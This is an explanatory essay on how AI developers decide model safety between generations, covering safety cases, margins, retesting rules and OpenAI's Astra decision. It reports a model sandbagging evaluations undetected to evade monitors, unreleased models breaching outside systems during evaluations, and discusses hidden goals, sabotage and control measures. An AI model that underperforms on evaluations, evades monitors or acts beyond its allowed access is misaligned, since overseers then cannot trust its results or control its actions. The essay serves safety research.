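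Barnett and Thiergart concede that missing a precursor need not be disastrous when the danger is human misuse. Thorough enough tests of the finished model could still find the ability before release, provided nobody steals the model first. Those tests may come too late if the danger is the model acting on its own, because it could do harm during training or while the developer uses it internally.

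## How safety decisions allow for the next model

Developers rarely have a reliable leading indicator when they decide whether to release a model. They usually argue that the model they have just tested cannot do serious harm, then repeat the argument for its successor.

### The inability argument as a structured case

Safety researchers call this an inability argument. When written out in full, it forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

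Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a safety case for cyberattacks using a classification by Clymer and colleagues that separates inability from other grounds for thinking a model safe. An inability argument holds that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards. A control argument holds that the existing safeguards would prevent the model from doing the harm, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the model would behave well even if it could do the harm. A near-zero score is direct evidence only for an inability argument.

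The template breaks one broad claim into narrower ones:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It does not make known kinds of attack much easier, and the developer will notice and respond to new kinds.
3. Even the easiest dangerous scenarios are beyond it. For example, it cannot make a technical non-expert as good as an apprentice security specialist at breaking into critical infrastructure.
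4. A model that could do this would score above a set level on two groups of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
5. The model scores below that level.

The score supports only the fifth claim. To support the first, the developer must also show that the scenarios cover the main dangers, that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the set level matches what real people can do, and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues list ways these steps could fail. For example, commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly, or a state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws.

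The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to them. A developer who was 95% confident in each of five independent claims would be only 77% confident that all five were true.

The case already depends partly on earlier models to detect deliberate underperformance. Goemans and colleagues expected fine-tuning to expose it unless the model's abilities had jumped suddenly, so they recommended watching the trend across a family of models. In 2024 they thought such deception very unlikely in the systems of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. The result shows only that Astra can do this, not that it tends to, but it makes a low score from a model of this kind harder to trust.

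### Renewing the argument instead of forecasting

The template covers a decision to deploy one model in one setting. Its conclusion is valid only while the facts behind it remain true. The developer therefore has to watch for better scaffolds and new kinds of attack, revise the case when they appear, and be able to take the model offline quickly.

The best defence of this argument is that it only has to hold until the next model. If evaluators test every model before release, a new safety case replaces the old one before the public can use the new model. A wrong guess about the successor therefore harms nobody, and the developer doesn't need to forecast anything.

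The defence holds for misuse by customers if the tests are good enough, but not for harm that a model does before its case is complete. This kind of harm occurred in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running ExploitGym, a dangerous-capability evaluation, so the harm came from the testing itself. To decide how securely to run a model's first test, a developer needs to estimate what the model can do, partly from the previous model's score.

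A test can also reveal a danger too late to prepare safeguards for a planned release, and the developer must then delay the release or go ahead without them.

### Safety margins

A developer that uses a safety margin commits to act while a model is still some distance below the capability threshold. The margin has to cover the growth in ability until the next test and the time needed to prepare safeguards.

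Suppose evaluators test every six months, safeguards take another three months to put in place, and time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks. Horizons would then grow 3.8-fold over those nine months, so the developer has to act when the model's horizon is about a quarter of the dangerous length. If the next model could be seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer needs an almost elevenfold margin. A zero on the dangerous task doesn't show how large the margin is, so evaluators would have to measure it on easier tasks.

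The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between the tested model and the threshold, but the company dropped the number a year later. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic thought the danger was minimal because abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

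OpenAI's framework creates a margin by setting two levels of danger, the first of which gives warning of the second. Under the 2025 version, a model rated High needs safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In cybersecurity, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and warned about six months later, in early August, that another might be Critical.

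A developer can also create a margin by acting as soon as it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, as Anthropic did for biological weapons in May 2025.

### Retesting rules and forecasts

Retesting rules limit how far models can advance between assessments. A summary titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, where effective compute means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued for short intervals because the important ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A threefold increase could therefore change a model's risks. Rules based on compute alone also miss much of the progress between generations.

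Anthropic's rules have moved from compute and fixed intervals towards observed progress:

| Version of Anthropic's policy | Margin below the threshold | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Sixfold buffer in scaling | Every three months |
| October 2024 | A case that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after training |
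| July 2026 | No fixed margin; an argument about each threat | Every three to six months, and after a significant advance |

The company lengthened the interval between tests in 2024 because the old three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. Even then, one round had finished three days late.

In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." New models have lately arrived about two months apart, so two or three generations could appear between reports. Anthropic therefore also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it allows itself 30 days for this analysis after determining that the risks of misalignment or automated research significantly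 exceed those of earlier models.

These triggers suit a fast and irregular pace better than a compute rule does. They also depend on Anthropic's judgment of what counts as significant, and when both models score zero on a test, the result is no evidence that the newer one has advanced.

Explicit forecasts play a smaller part. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to forecast catastrophic risks as well as evaluate them. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance on the same tasks. The July 2026 version includes a forecast in one threshold. Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects the rate of progress to double and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

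OpenAI has at least once prepared for a model before seeing its evaluation results. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk. Two months later, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High risk in cybersecurity.

OpenAI also announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, because models were approaching thresholds that it had mostly drawn up in 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The paper called full safety cases a long-term aim and said that work on a framework was still under way. Such a rule would move the safety decision from the release of a finished model to the training of the next one.

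Legal duties depend more on deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU AI Act and California's frontier-model law, covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

### How weak or infrequent tests delay detection

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how late evaluators might notice that a threshold has been crossed. The model places dangers on a single scale from mild to severe. Evaluators run tests along the scale and take the most severe danger they detect as their estimate. In the model, tests can miss an ability the AI system has but never report one it lacks, so the estimate is a lower bound.

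If tests detect dangers at a constant rate r per unit of the scale, the probability that evaluators have still not noticed the crossing when the true danger is d units past the threshold is

e^(−rd)

In the paper's worked case, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems become more dangerous by one unit per time step. Bova and colleagues compare strong testing with testing at a quarter of the detection rate. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

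| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, if evaluators notice the crossing | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance of never noticing it by the end of the scale | almost zero | 8% |
| The same chance if testing thins out above 6 | 9% | 41% |

In the last row, the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. Evaluators still catch most crossings if testing just past the threshold is strong, but with weak testing the chance of missing the crossing rises fivefold. The average delay falls slightly, to 1.27 steps, but only because the average leaves out the many crossings that evaluators would have caught late and now miss.

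Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should split their resources between tests near models' current ability and tests at the danger threshold. Evaluators who test only near current ability are unprepared for a sudden jump. If they test only at the threshold, they miss the trend towards it, as does a developer whose only evidence is a zero on the hardest task. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to estimate detection rates for real evaluations.

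Their calculations vary the strength of the tests but not the time between them. A simple extension shows how the two trade off. Suppose tests happen every T months and each has a probability q of catching a model that has crossed the threshold. The average delay is

T/2 + T(1 − q)/q

A thorough test every six months that catches 90% of dangerous models detects them after an average delay of 3.7 months. A rushed test every three months has the same average delay if it catches only 58%. On these assumptions, Anthropic's longer interval was an improvement only if the rushed tests were much worse than the thorough ones.

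The formula assumes that each test is an independent chance to notice the danger. If every test uses the same poor scaffold, the later ones will probably miss it for the same reason as the first. Bova and colleagues assume the opposite, that repeating an old test never reveals anything new. Real tests probably fall in between, so evaluators gain most from frequent testing if they also improve the tests.

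### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, but not Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

In early August 2026, a few days of tests on the unreleased Astra showed a large advance. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Without waiting for a definite finding, the company isolated the testing environments, tightened protection of the model's weights, began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions during training and evaluation, and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet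 the new standard.

OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development for safety reasons before. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, so the test results do not explain all of the response.

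On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. Astra might have seen the public ExploitBench weaknesses in training, so the company had built a new set from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did far better on these than Sol and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

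Reassessing safety for the new model largely worked for misuse by customers. OpenAI tested the model, found that the old conclusion no longer applied, and strengthened its safeguards before release. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

The defence worked less well inside the company. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, but the warning came from a model that OpenAI had already trained far enough to show the ability. Some of Astra's development had therefore taken place under weaker controls. A developer can fully meet such a rule only by tightening security before the first alarming result, on the basis of a forecast or a margin.

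### When limited ability is the main support

The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy allow a developer's first argument that a misaligned model won't commit sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations", meaning the model's inability to do it, as long as the risk is only just plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer should add monitoring, restrictions on what models can do internally, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive.

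Anthropic's own assessments show that starting point weakening. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Part of its case was that earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals. Anthropic gave this less weight than before because the gap in ability between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. It also admitted errors in training, monitoring and security that would be unacceptable with more capable models.

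In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

A conclusion with that support can be right about today's models but provide little information about the next one. Anthropic's method divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of attempting harm and, because its abilities are limited, a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk is then one in 1,000. If its successor is equally likely to attempt harm but would succeed half the time, the risk rises to one in 20, even if no safeguard has been weakened.

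A developer in this position should treat its low risk rating as temporary. It needs to know which measured ability would invalidate the argument for that rating, and have other safeguards working before a model has that ability. It should also repeat the assessment before it gives a stronger model wide access inside the company, since a misaligned model could do damage there without a public release. Reassessing within 30 days of noticing a higher risk may be too late to prevent that damage.

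### Acting too early and acting too late

If the danger never arrives, precautions will have wasted the developer's compute and kept a useful tool from people who defend computer systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 1.5% of test requests for advanced security work, while a version for vetted defenders answered 95%.

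Acting early is worthwhile, roughly, when the probability that the next model is dangerous is greater than C/H, where C is the cost of precautions and H is the harm they would prevent if it were. If the harm would be 100 times the cost, that threshold is 1%. On AISI's range "The Last Ones", two of the eight steps from one tested model to the next went from failure to success. The confidence interval for that rate is 3% to 65%, so even its low end is above 1%. The probability of serious harm is lower, because completing a simulated attack is a long way from causing a catastrophe, but a near-zero score on the current model would rarely be enough on its own to bring it below 1%.

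The calculation favours less disruptive precautions, such as better security for model weights, isolated test environments and safeguards prepared in advance, which remain useful even if the alarm was false. A long pause is much more disruptive, so it needs stronger evidence. OpenAI's response to Astra partly followed this order. The company introduced broad security measures at the first warning and restricted public access once the evidence was firmer.

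Competition makes it harder for a single company to justify pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for everyone, on the grounds that a pause by careful developers could let the least careful set the pace. It still says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in some circumstances. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

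That argument applies much less to preparing for the next model than to halting development, because a company can prepare without falling far behind. It is also weaker for a developer that publishes its model's weights. After a late warning, a company that controls access can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but as Goemans and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a model that others have already copied. Before publishing the weights, the developer has to allow for the scaffolds, tools and further training that people will add for as long as the copies exist.
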